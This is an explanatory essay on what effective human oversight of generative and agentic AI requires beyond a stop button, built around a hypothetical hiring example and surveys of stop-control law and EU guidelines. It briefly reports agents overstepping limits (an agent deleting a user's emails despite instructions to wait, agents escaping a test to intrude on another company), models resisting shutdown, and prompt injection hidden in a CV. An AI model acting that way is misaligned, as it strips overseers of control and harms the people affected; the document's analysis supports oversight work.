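# What meaningful human oversight of generative AI requires beyond a stop control

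## Human oversight and the points at which a person can intervene

Human oversight of an AI system is a person's ability to follow what the system does, judge it, and change or reject the result in time to make a difference. Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content in response to instructions. Its most visible oversight tool is usually a stop control, which is any means of halting the running system, from a button in a chat window to cutting off its access to accounts. A person can also intervene before the system starts, while checking the result, and after the result has been published or put to use.

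*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as the deliberate activity of monitoring a system's operation and output and intervening when a risk requires it. The framework, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, calls oversight deliberate because an organisation has to choose people for it, train them and give them a role in its procedures.

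Everyday use of generative AI is often different. A hypothetical shop manager with no technical training, who will serve as a running example, has received 500 job applications. She asks a general-purpose AI assistant to rank them, invite the best 20 applicants to an interview and send the other 480 a polite rejection.

### The model and the program around it

The manager uses a general-purpose AI assistant that nobody built for hiring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that general-purpose AI learns patterns from large amounts of data and can therefore do many kinds of task instead of one specialised job. Her assistant has at least two parts, a model and the components around it. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI model as something that takes in inputs and generates outputs, and an AI system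 as an application that combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or content filters, so that people can use it.

The model alone cannot send a letter. Given the applications and an instruction, it generates text, such as a ranked list or a draft refusal. To send the refusal, the surrounding program has to treat some of that text as a request to use the e-mail account, carry out the request, and feed the result back to the model, which then generates the next step. An assistant that works through several such steps without a person performing each one is an AI agent. *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, draws the same contrast between assistants that answer a specific prompt and agents that pursue a goal on their own.

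*Trustworthy agents in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) divides the agent further, into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails under which the model operates. The tools are the services it can use, such as e-mail or a calendar. The environment is where the agent runs, which determines the files and systems it can reach.

The manager can intervene in either the model or the program. The two can look much alike to her, but they are not equally reliable. If she types "send nothing until I have looked", she is instructing the model, which may misapply the instruction. If she blocks the e-mail tool in the settings, the program should refuse to send whatever text the model generates. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, call the second kind of restriction containment, because it limits what an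 agent can do regardless of how the model is disposed to behave.

### Five roles and one shop manager

The provider is the company that develops the assistant and puts it on the market. The deployer, here the business that runs the shop, uses it under its own authority. The user types the instructions, and the overseer watches the system and corrects it. The people affected by the outcome are the 500 applicants, who never use the assistant and may see nothing of it except a letter.

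One person can hold several of these roles. Gaube and colleagues describe a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and also overrides its wrong findings, which makes her both user and overseer. A senior radiologist audits decisions, and safety officers watch for gradual changes in the tool's performance. In their worked example from hiring, an AI system scores recorded job interviews. A hiring manager trained in assessing applicants judges whether each person's score is usable, a technician tracks how the scores shift between groups, and compliance officers examine reported fairness problems. Even with this many people involved, writing down who did what exposed a risk that responsibility would fall between two formally designated overseers.

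The shop has no technician or compliance officer, so its manager is both user and overseer, though nobody appointed her to the second role or prepared her for it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper, argues that much of the oversight of generative AI falls to users like her. They are expected to check chat services' answers and respond to agents' permission requests, but the means of doing either job well are "virtually absent".

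Holding both roles can also divide her loyalties. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfairness. If the only remedy for an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, accept that one person may have to do both, and treat the loss of critical distance as a design problem. One of their remedies is an independent reviewer at another level of the organisation. That may be too much for a small shop, but a colleague could do a modest version by reading a few dozen of the rejected applications.

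### One decision cycle in five stages

A decision cycle is one pass from setting a task, through the system's output and its use, to any later correction. Baum and colleagues divide an agent's run into specification, action and inspection. They draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who gave the supervisor of an automated process five functions: to plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. The shop manager has different things to do when a ranking is generated, reviewed and acted on, so splitting the action phase into these three gives her cycle five stages.

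She can first intervene when she sets the task and the permissions. She can say what the job requires, which considerations must not count, which files the assistant may open and which steps need her consent. Anthropic explains that users of Claude's apps can set an action to run always, to wait for approval or not to run at all, so the agent may read a calendar freely but must ask before it sends an invitation. Baum and colleagues would have her settle four things in advance: the purpose, the limits of the agent's authority, the values to weigh where the rules give no answer, and the conditions under which it must come back to her. It would be sensible to include finding a file it cannot read among those conditions.

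She knows what makes a good shop assistant, but to do this well she also has to know how a reasonable instruction can go wrong, which is harder. An instruction as harmless-sounding as "Prefer a steady work history" could lower the ranking of everyone who took years out to care for a relative. In the running example of Baum and colleagues, an agent handles a research leader's correspondence and declines meetings on her behalf. Each refusal is reasonable on its own, but over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on students who need supervision. Baum and colleagues propose writing down what one can and revising it after each run, since they do not expect anyone to foresee all such problems.

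Once the assistant starts generating, the manager can watch, add an instruction or interrupt. She would need to know what normal progress looks like, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. She would also need to know about prompt injection, or she would not look for it. The applications come from strangers, and one of them could hide a line in a CV telling the assistant to put that applicant first. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such attacks and monitors for them, but still says that its safeguards are no guarantee.

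Before any letter goes out, the reviewer can compare the ranked list with the applications, move people up or down, or discard the ranking and start again. To judge the ranking, she has to know what the applications say, but reading them is the work she handed over. Gaube and colleagues break monitoring into three requirements: the relevant signs have to be available, and the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. In their example, a hiring manager gets a warning when poor audio has garbled an interview transcript, so the manager knows when to distrust a score. A ranked list with a fluent sentence beside each name may not include any such warning. Mitchell and colleagues also note that there is often no single correct answer to check open-ended output against.

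Sterz and colleagues explain that seeing a system's output first can pull a person's judgement towards it. One remedy they discuss is for the overseer to form her own view before looking. The manager could read thirty applications and pick her favourites before opening the ranking. This would take longer, but it might also reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept output because a system produced it.

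At the fourth stage the program acts on the output, here by sending the letters. The manager may have to approve them, one at a time or all together, or they may go out unless she objects. Baum and Laux call a required approval a "gate" and a chance to veto a "switch". If she is away from her desk, a switch lets all 500 letters go out, while a gate holds them back. A gate is probably safer when the manager is inattentive, but clicking "approve" without judging the letters is not oversight. Baum and Laux hold that an overseer must be systematically prepared, and in a position to monitor consciously and step in. For that, the manager needs to know which letter goes to whom, what it commits the shop to, and whether she can take it back.

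The last stage is correcting mistakes afterwards. She can write to an applicant whom the shop wrongly turned down, add that person to the interviews, change her instructions for the next vacancy and report the fault to the provider. But first she has to learn of the mistake. She will find out when an unsuitable applicant turns up for an interview, but suitable applicants who are refused mostly just go away, so the errors she hears about will be a skewed sample. To find the others, she would have to go back through the refusals with a record of what the assistant did. Changing the instructions also does nothing for people who already have their letters. Baum and Laux make the general point that periodic review shapes how a process runs next time but doesn't change the decision already made.

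### The four conditions of effective oversight

A person may have five places to intervene and still be unable to use them. Sterz and colleagues, who come from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they identify four conditions an overseer needs to achieve it.

| Condition | Definition in Sterz and colleagues | What it would mean for the shop manager |
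|---|---|---|
| Causal power | "power to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world" | She can change the ranking, hold back a letter or put a wrong refusal right |
| Epistemic access | "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation" | She knows enough about the applications, the ranking and her own options to spot a mistake and choose a remedy |
| Self-control | The person can decide on any course of action open to them and carry it through | She is alert, and free to stop and read |
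| Fitting intentions | "intentions that are fitting for their role" | She wants a fair and sound selection more than she wants the task finished |

An overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold, so strength in one does not make up for the absence of another. Someone who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles may have every control and reading in front of them and still fail because the job is too dull for any normal person to stay focused. A racist who oversees university admissions could have power, knowledge and self-control and use all three to mark down applicants of colour.

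Sterz and colleagues do not list technical training as a requirement. They leave even competence out of the definition, although they think an overseer without it is unlikely to be effective. In their view, an overseer needs enough knowledge to deal with the risk at hand, which may include knowledge of the subject or of social norms, and can be ignorant of the rest. A non-expert user could therefore be an overseer. The shop manager need not know how a language model works, but she does need to know that it can misread a CV and to have some way of noticing when it has.

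Sterz and colleagues also use the first three conditions together to define moral responsibility, so a person who could not have known about an error was not responsible for preventing it, even if their job description clearly assigns them the task. Baum and colleagues are stricter with people who delegate to agents. They hold that whoever sets an agent to work must answer for what it does, even without being at fault, because that person could have taken precautions beforehand. For the shop manager, the question then becomes how much the product showed her at the first stage, when she granted permission to send.

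This analysis is conceptual, and the definition contains no measured threshold. Sterz and colleagues call their account one of several possible ones, and they leave words such as "sufficient" vague on purpose because a factory and an admissions office need different things. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so the practical test is whether oversight is effective enough for its setting. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, adopts the four conditions and adds that motivating, satisfying work may make fitting intentions more likely. Gaube and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2024 paper, judge effectiveness by whether harms become rarer and less severe. A shop can use the four conditions to see in advance why its oversight is likely to fail, but it has to count the wrong refusals to learn whether the oversight worked.

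A stop control meets at most part of the first condition. For a factory robot working beside a person, Sterz and colleagues think a stop button or manual control may be what the overseer needs, because the danger comes from the robot's movement. For an AI tool that recommends university applicants, they suggest the ability to overwrite or disregard the output and to report problems to the provider. The shop manager's case is like the second. If she halts the assistant after 200 letters, she usefully keeps the other 300 from being sent, but the ranking doesn't change and 200 people still have their letters.

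Even that partial power can be an illusion. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work. They add that a split-second chance to override may be too short for anyone to use. Even a working button does not supply the other three conditions. It does not help the manager see that applicant 312 deserved an interview, stay attentive through a long list, or care about the result, and without those she has no good way of deciding when to press it.

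## What a stop control does and what it leaves undone

Pressing the stop button comes about halfway through the process of halting an AI system. Someone first has to notice a problem, decide that it is serious enough to stop the system, and have the authority to do so. The system then has to stop and reach a safe state, in which it causes no further harm and leaves nothing dangerous half done. Afterward, people have to repair the damage, and someone has to decide when the system may run again.

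### From noticing to halting

Suppose the shop manager has let her assistant send its replies without asking for approval. She opens the sent folder, sees a refusal addressed to someone with ten years of shop experience, and wonders whether the ranking has gone wrong. Several things could still go wrong before the assistant stops, and there are examples of each from older machines. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) traces how escalators, chemical plants, railways and aircraft came to have rules for stopping, and asks how much of this applies to AI agents.

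People can receive a warning and still not notice the problem. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, several alarms reached the control room during a leak of toxic methyl mercaptan. The staff attributed them to a familiar build-up of condensate in the vent pipes, and four workers died. The manager gets no alarm, only one odd refusal, which could also be a sound decision about an applicant whose CV she has forgotten.

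Deciding to stop is hard even for trained people with a clear rule. Pilots must break off an unstable landing approach and go around, but they do so only about 3% of the time, according to a Flight Safety Foundation report cited by Perez. The manager has no rule, and she has a reason to wait, because she may have to finish the job by hand if she stops the assistant.

She has the authority to stop it. A colleague who saw the same refusal on the shop's computer might lack that authority or not know the password. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California changed its refinery rules to deal with the same problem, that people who see a danger may not be allowed to act on it. Any employee may now recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and the qualified operator in charge may order one.

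People who have the authority and the means to stop a machine may still not do it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two of them pulled at him briefly, but nobody pressed the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. A program that accepts stop commands also has to check who is giving them. Perez reports that one AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges after a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's.

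The person who gives the signal also needs to know that it worked. When smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm and saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. According to Perez, the alarm worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers that anyone had received it. The manager likewise needs to see that the sending has stopped, and a greyed-out button would not prove that.

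### Four kinds of halt

Perez lists six places where someone could halt an AI agent: the model, the program's connections to tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different firms often control these places, and stopping the agent at one can leave work running at another. An everyday user will probably encounter four kinds of halt.

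| Halt | What ends | What may go on | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a reply in a chat window | The model generates no more text | Steps that the program has already begun | The user |
| Ending an agent's run | The program takes no further steps in this task | Scheduled messages and instructions that other services already hold | The user, or whoever operates the program's server |
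| Revoking access to an account | The program can no longer use that account | The run itself, perhaps through another tool | The account holder |
| Withdrawing a model from service | The model answers nobody | Programs that used the model, and requests they have already issued | The model's provider |

A user may not be able to tell from the screen whether a stop button ends only the text generation or the whole run. If the program has already written 500 letters to job applicants, stopping the text generation won't prevent it from sending them. Disconnecting the mail account is more dependable, but the program may retry or try another route. If it can also write to applicants through a recruitment website, the manager has to close that account too.

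A job applicant has no say in the withdrawal of a model, though it can affect her. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, ending on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter to block a known way around the models' safeguards. A shop using Fable 5 to hire staff that week would have lost its assistant for reasons unrelated to its applicants, and any mistaken rejections it had already sent would have stood.

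### The harm done before a halt

A halt prevents only actions that have not happened yet. How many have happened by then depends on how fast the system acts and how long the people take:

**harm before the halt = rate of action × (time to notice + time to decide and reach the control + time to take effect)**

Suppose the assistant sends 40 replies a minute. The manager takes 3 minutes to notice the problem and 1 minute to decide and reach the control, and the halt takes effect half a minute later. By then the assistant has sent 40 × (3 + 1 + 0.5) = 180 replies. The halt prevents the other 320 from going out, but it doesn't undo any of the 180.

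A faster stop button would not help her much. An instant halt would prevent 20 of those 180 replies, whereas noticing the problem two minutes sooner would prevent 80. The whole job takes only twelve and a half minutes, so if she first sees the problem after eleven minutes, the halt takes effect just as the last reply goes out.

She could also slow the assistant to 4 replies a minute. It would then send 18 replies in the same four and a half minutes. Sending all the replies would take about two hours, which hardly matters to people waiting to hear about a job.

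Perez proposes that the law require a delay between the instruction and its final effect for some actions that are hard to reverse. A payment would be held before it settles, a deletion would stay recoverable, and a message would be held before release. If the shop's mail program held each reply for ten minutes, all 180 would still be in the outbox when the assistant halted, and the manager could delete them. Perez would limit these delays to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait, with exceptions where waiting would itself be dangerous.

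The formula counts actions, but harm may not be proportional to their number. Most of the 180 replies may be refusals that the manager would have sent herself, while in another job a single deleted file could do more harm than all 180 replies. The formula also assumes that a working control is within reach.

### An agent that its user could not stop in time

In February 2026, Summer Yue watched an AI agent delete hundreds of her emails and could not stop it from her phone. Yue is a director of alignment at Meta, where she works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. The agent, OpenClaw, was running on her desktop computer, a Mac mini.

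Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reproduces Yue's account. She had asked the agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which she said made her "overconfident". Her real inbox was far larger. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session fills that space, the agent's program compresses the earlier material (known as compaction). Yue believes her instruction to wait was lost in the compression. She ran to the computer and killed all the agent's processes, but the damage was already done.

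Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, mentions her screenshots of earlier stop messages, sent from her phone, that had no effect. Perez warns that a typed instruction, however firmly worded, may be only one of several factors that determine what a model does. Killing the processes, by contrast, ended the program that was carrying out the deletions. In terms of the formula, Yue seems to have noticed and decided quickly but lost time reaching a control that worked.

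The evidence comes from a single witness, Yue. Fortune (2026) quotes the same post as the other outlets, and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, gives an AI-generated summary of the story. Yue was reporting her own embarrassment, so there is little reason to doubt that the agent deleted her e-mails and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. The cause is less certain, because she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files but said she might have missed one. One case is also not enough to tell how often this happens.

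IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports a worry among readers of Yue's post that less technical users would have little means of intervening. That seems right. Yue knew which computer the agent was running on and how to end its processes. The shop manager's assistant may well run on its provider's servers, in which case she could not get to the machine to stop it. While the letters were going out, she would have to think of disconnecting the mail account and know where to find that setting.

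Afterwards the agent generated an apology and reported that it had stored a firm rule to show its plan and get approval before acting. Yue had originally asked for much the same thing, though a stored rule may last longer.

### What is left after a halt

After the shop's assistant halts, 180 applicants have replies, 320 do not, and the manager no longer trusts its ranking. Stopping the assistant doesn't improve the ranking or show her which refusals were wrong, so she still has to read the applications before she can correct any mistakes.

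Stopping halfway can also cause harm. If the assistant was sending the refusals first, the 20 people it meant to invite have heard nothing and may take other jobs. Perez points out that a halted agent can leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and someone has to deal with each of them. In a chemical plant, the running process keeps heat and pressure under control. An abrupt shutdown can cause the release that the operators were trying to prevent, so they have to shut the plant down in a set order.

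A stopped system can still be dangerous. On 5 July 2013 a railway engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on its air brakes. Later that night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut it down, as the railway's instructions directed, which left no running locomotive to supply the air brakes. The pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and derailed. The fire and explosions killed 47 people. The emergency orders that followed in Canada and the United States dealt with securing trains after they stop.

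Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires that a high-risk system can come to a halt "in a safe state", but Perez notes that the Act neither defines a safe state nor explains how to reach one. For the shop, it might mean an empty outbox, no scheduled messages, a disconnected mail account and a complete list of who has received what, which is easy to overlook. Perez warns that cutting the power can destroy or corrupt the logs that people need to reconstruct events, and without those logs the manager cannot repair the damage the system has caused.

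Resuming also requires a decision. If the manager presses "resume" without changing anything, the next 320 replies will follow the same ranking as the first 180. In March 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator grounded the aircraft before anyone had established the cause, but let planes already in the air land. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections every aircraft needed before flying again. Perez finds no equivalent of this sequence in AI governance.

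### Who may stop what, and on what evidence

Perez argues that a stop is an institutional practice as well as a device. He poses four questions for its designers: what can be stopped ("technical affordances"), who may stop it ("interruption authority"), what evidence justifies stopping ("epistemic triggers"), and whose knowledge counts in that decision ("epistemic standing").

In the dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5, only the first question had a clear answer, since Anthropic could cut off access. The government based its case on a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the workaround was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. They also disagreed about who should make the final decision on the models' safety. The shop has the same problem on a smaller scale. An applicant who complains that her refusal makes no sense may be the first person with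 good evidence of a fault, but her complaint stops nothing unless someone at the shop treats it as a reason to investigate.

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms and near harms, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful system. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each independently coded 1,400 incidents. Perez settled their disagreements through his own review and rules he had set beforehand. He dropped the incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

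In 972 of these incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Perez defines a stop strictly. When a security robot collided with a small child in a shopping centre, the operators withdrew their robots within days, but Perez doesn't count this as a stop because the harm was already complete. Companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers stopped the system in most of the other 241 incidents. Automatic or built-in cut-offs, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped it in only 32.

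Perez also asked what would have made a stop possible in the 972 unstopped incidents. In 340 of them, someone had a stop available and did not use it. In the other 632, something needed for a stop was missing. He judged that in 506 cases it was the legal or institutional authority to use, or to make someone use, a means that already existed, and in 126 it was the technology. Missing technology was more common than missing authority in incidents of physical harm (51 to 13) and in those involving systems that act on their own over several steps (30 to 5). Those 30 include 15 vehicles and 8 robots but only 6 software agents, so most of them are unlike the manager's assistant.

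The study has limits, most of which Perez acknowledges. The database holds only reported incidents and probably omits stops that quietly prevented harm, so the study's 80% figure is not the rate for AI failures in general. In 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five.

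The finding that most reported harms continued without a stop is more reliable than the split between authority and technology. Perez's instructions treated deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms as gaps in the law, and Claude cited that rule in its stated reasons for 331 of the 506 cases. A reader who thinks the main obstacle in those cases is the lack of reliable screening would get a very different split between authority and technology. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 82.6% had no stop.

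Perez then examined forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own frameworks. Seven contain a binding stop requirement: the EU AI Act, two Korean acts, two sets of Chinese measures, a Vietnamese law and a Californian one. These requirements vary considerably. The Californian law, for example, requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

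Only the EU AI Act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean acts provide for stopping a system in operation. In the EU, private parties are responsible for doing so, including deployers, who must suspend use when a risk appears. None of the seven fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume. The proportion depends on how the documents are counted, because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots with much the same content, and several others are voluntary.

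### The case for a stop control

A stop control is still worth having, because using it requires less knowledge than any other remedy. The manager can halt the assistant on a suspicion alone, whereas to correct the ranking she has to know which applicants deserved better. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected an intrusion into its systems and shut it out without knowing where it came from. Four days later, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, which had broken out of a test. If Hugging Face had waited for that explanation before acting, the intruders would have had four more days in its systems.

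This matters most for non-expert users, who may sense that something is wrong long before they can say what. A mistaken halt would delay the shop manager by a few minutes, provided she can resume where she left off, while a justified one protects the 320 people still waiting. People can also learn to use such a control. After the death near Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign to remind riders of the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. This one case suggests that a reminder can shorten the slowest part of a halt.

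Some models have resisted shutdown in experiments, so Perez wants stops to rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or get round.

Perez regards stopping as narrower than oversight because a stop is a fail-safe, used when the ordinary safeguards have failed, and does none of the supervising that comes before. Perez also considers it broader in one respect, since some stops need no person. Certified flight-control systems can take over from the crew, and a machine can halt itself before calling for someone. The manager could likewise set the mail program to pause after every 20 replies. The formula would then no longer include her time to notice, and at most 20 replies could go out before the first pause.

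Perez concludes from this that oversight is the wrong starting point for law on stopping AI systems, since it puts a person at what may be the weakest point. He may well be right about emergency powers over a fast or resistant system. In the shop, though, 20 replies have already been sent when the automatic pause takes effect, and somebody has to read enough of the applications to decide what to do about the other 480.

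## What the EU's 2019 guidelines require

In April 2019, the High-Level Expert Group on AI published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which set out what people need to use and supervise AI systems well. The European Commission had set up the group the year before, with 52 members from companies such as Airbus and Google, universities, and bodies that represent consumers and workers. The guidelines include a stop button as one item on a checklist, alongside questions about who is in control and whether people rely too heavily on the system.

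### A voluntary document

The High-Level Expert Group on AI first released its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) for consultation. The draft received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's web page for the final text, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group said the draft complemented existing law and was neither binding nor an official Commission document. The final version is also voluntary, although recital 27 of the AI Act refers to it.

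The guidelines list human agency and oversight first among seven requirements, though the group regards all seven as equally important. The other six cover technical safety, privacy and data handling, transparency, fair treatment of different groups, effects on society and the environment, and accountability.

The draft guidelines listed ten requirements in alphabetical order. Oversight was fourth, under the title "Governance of AI Autonomy", and respect for human autonomy was sixth. The group then merged the two, so users' understanding of a system and their control over it now fall under the same heading.

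### What users should be able to understand

The merged requirement begins with fundamental rights, the human rights that EU law protects, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. If a system could harm these rights, the guidelines call for an impact assessment before development starts and a way to receive outside feedback.

*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), the final checklist from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, includes sample questions for such an assessment, such as whether the system could disadvantage people because of their sex, age or disability, among other grounds, and whether the organisation has ways to test for this and correct it. If the shop manager worked through these questions before giving her instructions, she might notice that "prefer a steady work history", which penalises career breaks, would probably count against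 more women than men.

Under the next part, human agency, users should have the knowledge and tools to understand an AI system and interact with it "to a satisfactory degree". Where possible, they should also be able to assess the system for themselves and challenge it. The shop manager, for instance, would understand her assistant well enough if she knew that it can misread a CV and what it does with a file it cannot open. She could assess it by running it on an old vacancy whose applicants she remembers. To challenge a ranking, she would need reasons she can check against the applications, and a way to change the order.

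These are modest demands. A provider could argue that a help page is satisfactory, or that letting users test the system isn't possible.

The draft went further in some respects, giving users the right to decide whether to be subject to AI decision-making, to know when they are dealing with an AI system, and to opt out and withdraw. The central right in the final version is the narrower right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The guidelines describe it as a right of users, but in hiring, the people who need it are the applicants. In its 2020 list, the group separates "end-users" from "subjects", the people a system affects.

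The group also changed what it expected laypeople to understand. The draft called for laypeople to be able to understand "the causality of the algorithmic decision-making process" whenever a system had a significant impact on people's lives. That was ambitious, since the group acknowledged a few paragraphs later that giving clear reasons for the output of neural networks was an unsolved problem. The final guidelines call instead for explanations suited to the person receiving them. The shop manager doesn't need an account of the model's internal calculations if she can see which parts of a CV the assistant relied on and which it left out.

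### Three forms of human oversight

The guidelines name three forms of oversight, and the High-Level Expert Group on AI uses the same definitions in its 2020 list.

**Human-in-the-loop** means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The shop manager would have this if she could change or reject each applicant's result before it took effect.

The guidelines define **human-on-the-loop** as the capability to intervene during the system's design cycle and monitor its operation. Many people use the term more narrowly, for someone who watches a running system and can step in. Read strictly, the guidelines' definition would exclude the manager, who had no part in building her assistant. But Baum and Laux, though they do not discuss the guidelines, point out that a deployer has its own cycle of design, operation and inspection while the provider's product is already in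 service. On that view, the manager does some designing when she writes the instructions and sets the permissions.

**Human-in-command** is the capability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it. This can mean not using it in a particular situation, deciding how much discretion people keep, or ensuring that someone can override its decisions. The manager is in command if she can decide that the assistant may sort applications but may not refuse anyone. The wider effects are harder to judge because, if thousands of shops use the same assistant, it may misjudge some applicants in the same way everywhere they apply, and no single manager would see it.

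The names do not appear in the 2018 draft, where the group called only for more or earlier human intervention as a system's impact on society grows. The draft also stated plainly that users, particularly at work, should be allowed to depart from a system's recommendations. The final version lists the ability to override a decision as one of several things that being in command "can include".

The group concedes that intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". Sometimes the system acts too fast, as in Baum and Laux's example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, before anyone could approve or correct the decision. Waiting for approval would also defeat the purpose of the brakes. A person can still adjust beforehand how readily the car brakes, perhaps within limits set by law.

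In the shop, the obstacle is the number of applications. If the manager spends three minutes on each of 500 applications, checking them all takes 25 hours, so the assistant saves her little time. She could approve 500 letters much faster, but probably without thinking about them. It may be better to examine the doubtful cases closely and check a sample of the rest, provided something else protects the applicants whose papers she never reads.

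### Less oversight, more testing

Under the guidelines, the less oversight people can exercise over an AI system, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance it needs, all other things being equal. Testing is meant to find faults before they affect anyone. Governance covers the rules and responsibilities around the system, such as who may change its settings and who investigates complaints.

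In the draft, the High-Level Expert Group on AI had required more testing the more autonomy people gave a system. The final rule is similar but can lead to different results. Suppose an experienced recruiter and a manager who has never hired anyone use the same assistant with the same permissions. The draft's rule would require the same testing for both uses, because the assistant is equally autonomous. The final rule requires more for the manager's use, because she is less able to catch the assistant's mistakes.

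That gives providers a reason to test products for the general public especially thoroughly. It also means a safeguard that works for trained staff may not be enough when untrained people use the same product.

The draft also says that conventional software tests are insufficient, because the same AI system may respond differently from one run to the next. Testing should start early and continue after deployment, cover the whole system and not only its data, and involve as diverse a group of testers as possible. Before a system carries out a command, a check should compare the command with the earlier results and with the policies people have set. In the shop, a simple program could hold back any refusal addressed to someone on the list of 20 people to invite.

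The provider cannot do all of this testing. It may know how often its assistant misreads a CV, but it has never seen this shop's vacancy or the manager's instructions. The manager would have to try the assistant on a few dozen old applications herself, or ask someone else to do it.

The guidelines require more testing when there is less human oversight, but they do not specify how much more. Some failures are also hard to find in advance. The draft warns that a system may go wrong as feedback about its results becomes sparser. In hiring, for example, employers rarely learn what became of the people they turned down.

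### A stop button among other questions

The group wrote a list of questions organisations could ask about their own systems to help them apply the requirements. A preliminary version appeared in the 2018 draft and a pilot version in the 2019 guidelines. Organisations tested the pilot version from June to December 2019, and the final version, usually known as ALTAI, followed in July 2020. The table compares the questions most relevant to oversight.

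| Subject | 2018 draft | 2019 pilot list | 2020 final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Is there a "stop button" for self-learning systems and for those that decide autonomously? | Can a button or procedure safely abort an operation? Does it stop everything, stop part of it or hand control to a person? | Can a button or procedure safely abort an operation? |
| The overseer | Who checks that people keep ultimate responsibility? | Who is the "human in control", and when and with what tools can that person intervene? | Which of the three forms of oversight apply? |
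| Training | Do the people accountable have the necessary skills? | No question about training overseers | Have the overseers had specific training in how to exercise oversight? |
| Noticing faults | How does the organisation audit and remedy problems with the system's autonomy? | How does it detect that something could go wrong, and respond? | Can it detect and respond to harmful effects on users and subjects? |
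| Over-reliance | No question | Are there safeguards against overconfidence or over-reliance at work? | Are there procedures to stop end-users relying too much on the system? |

In the draft and the pilot list, the question about a stop control covered only self-learning or autonomous systems. The 2020 list makes it a separate question that applies to any system. This is an improvement for users of ordinary chat assistants, which the earlier versions might not have covered.

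But the group left out the pilot list's useful follow-up question about what the procedure stops. The shop manager needs to know whether her button halts the outgoing letters or only the text on her screen, and a provider can truthfully answer "yes" to the 2020 question in either case. The group also dropped the question about who is in control and when that person can intervene.

Feedback from the pilot may explain these cuts. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). The High-Level Expert Group on AI responded with fewer and plainer questions and fewer adjectives open to interpretation, according to its website *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which hosts the final list. One question in the pilot list, for example, was whether organisations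 had considered the "appropriate" level of human control.

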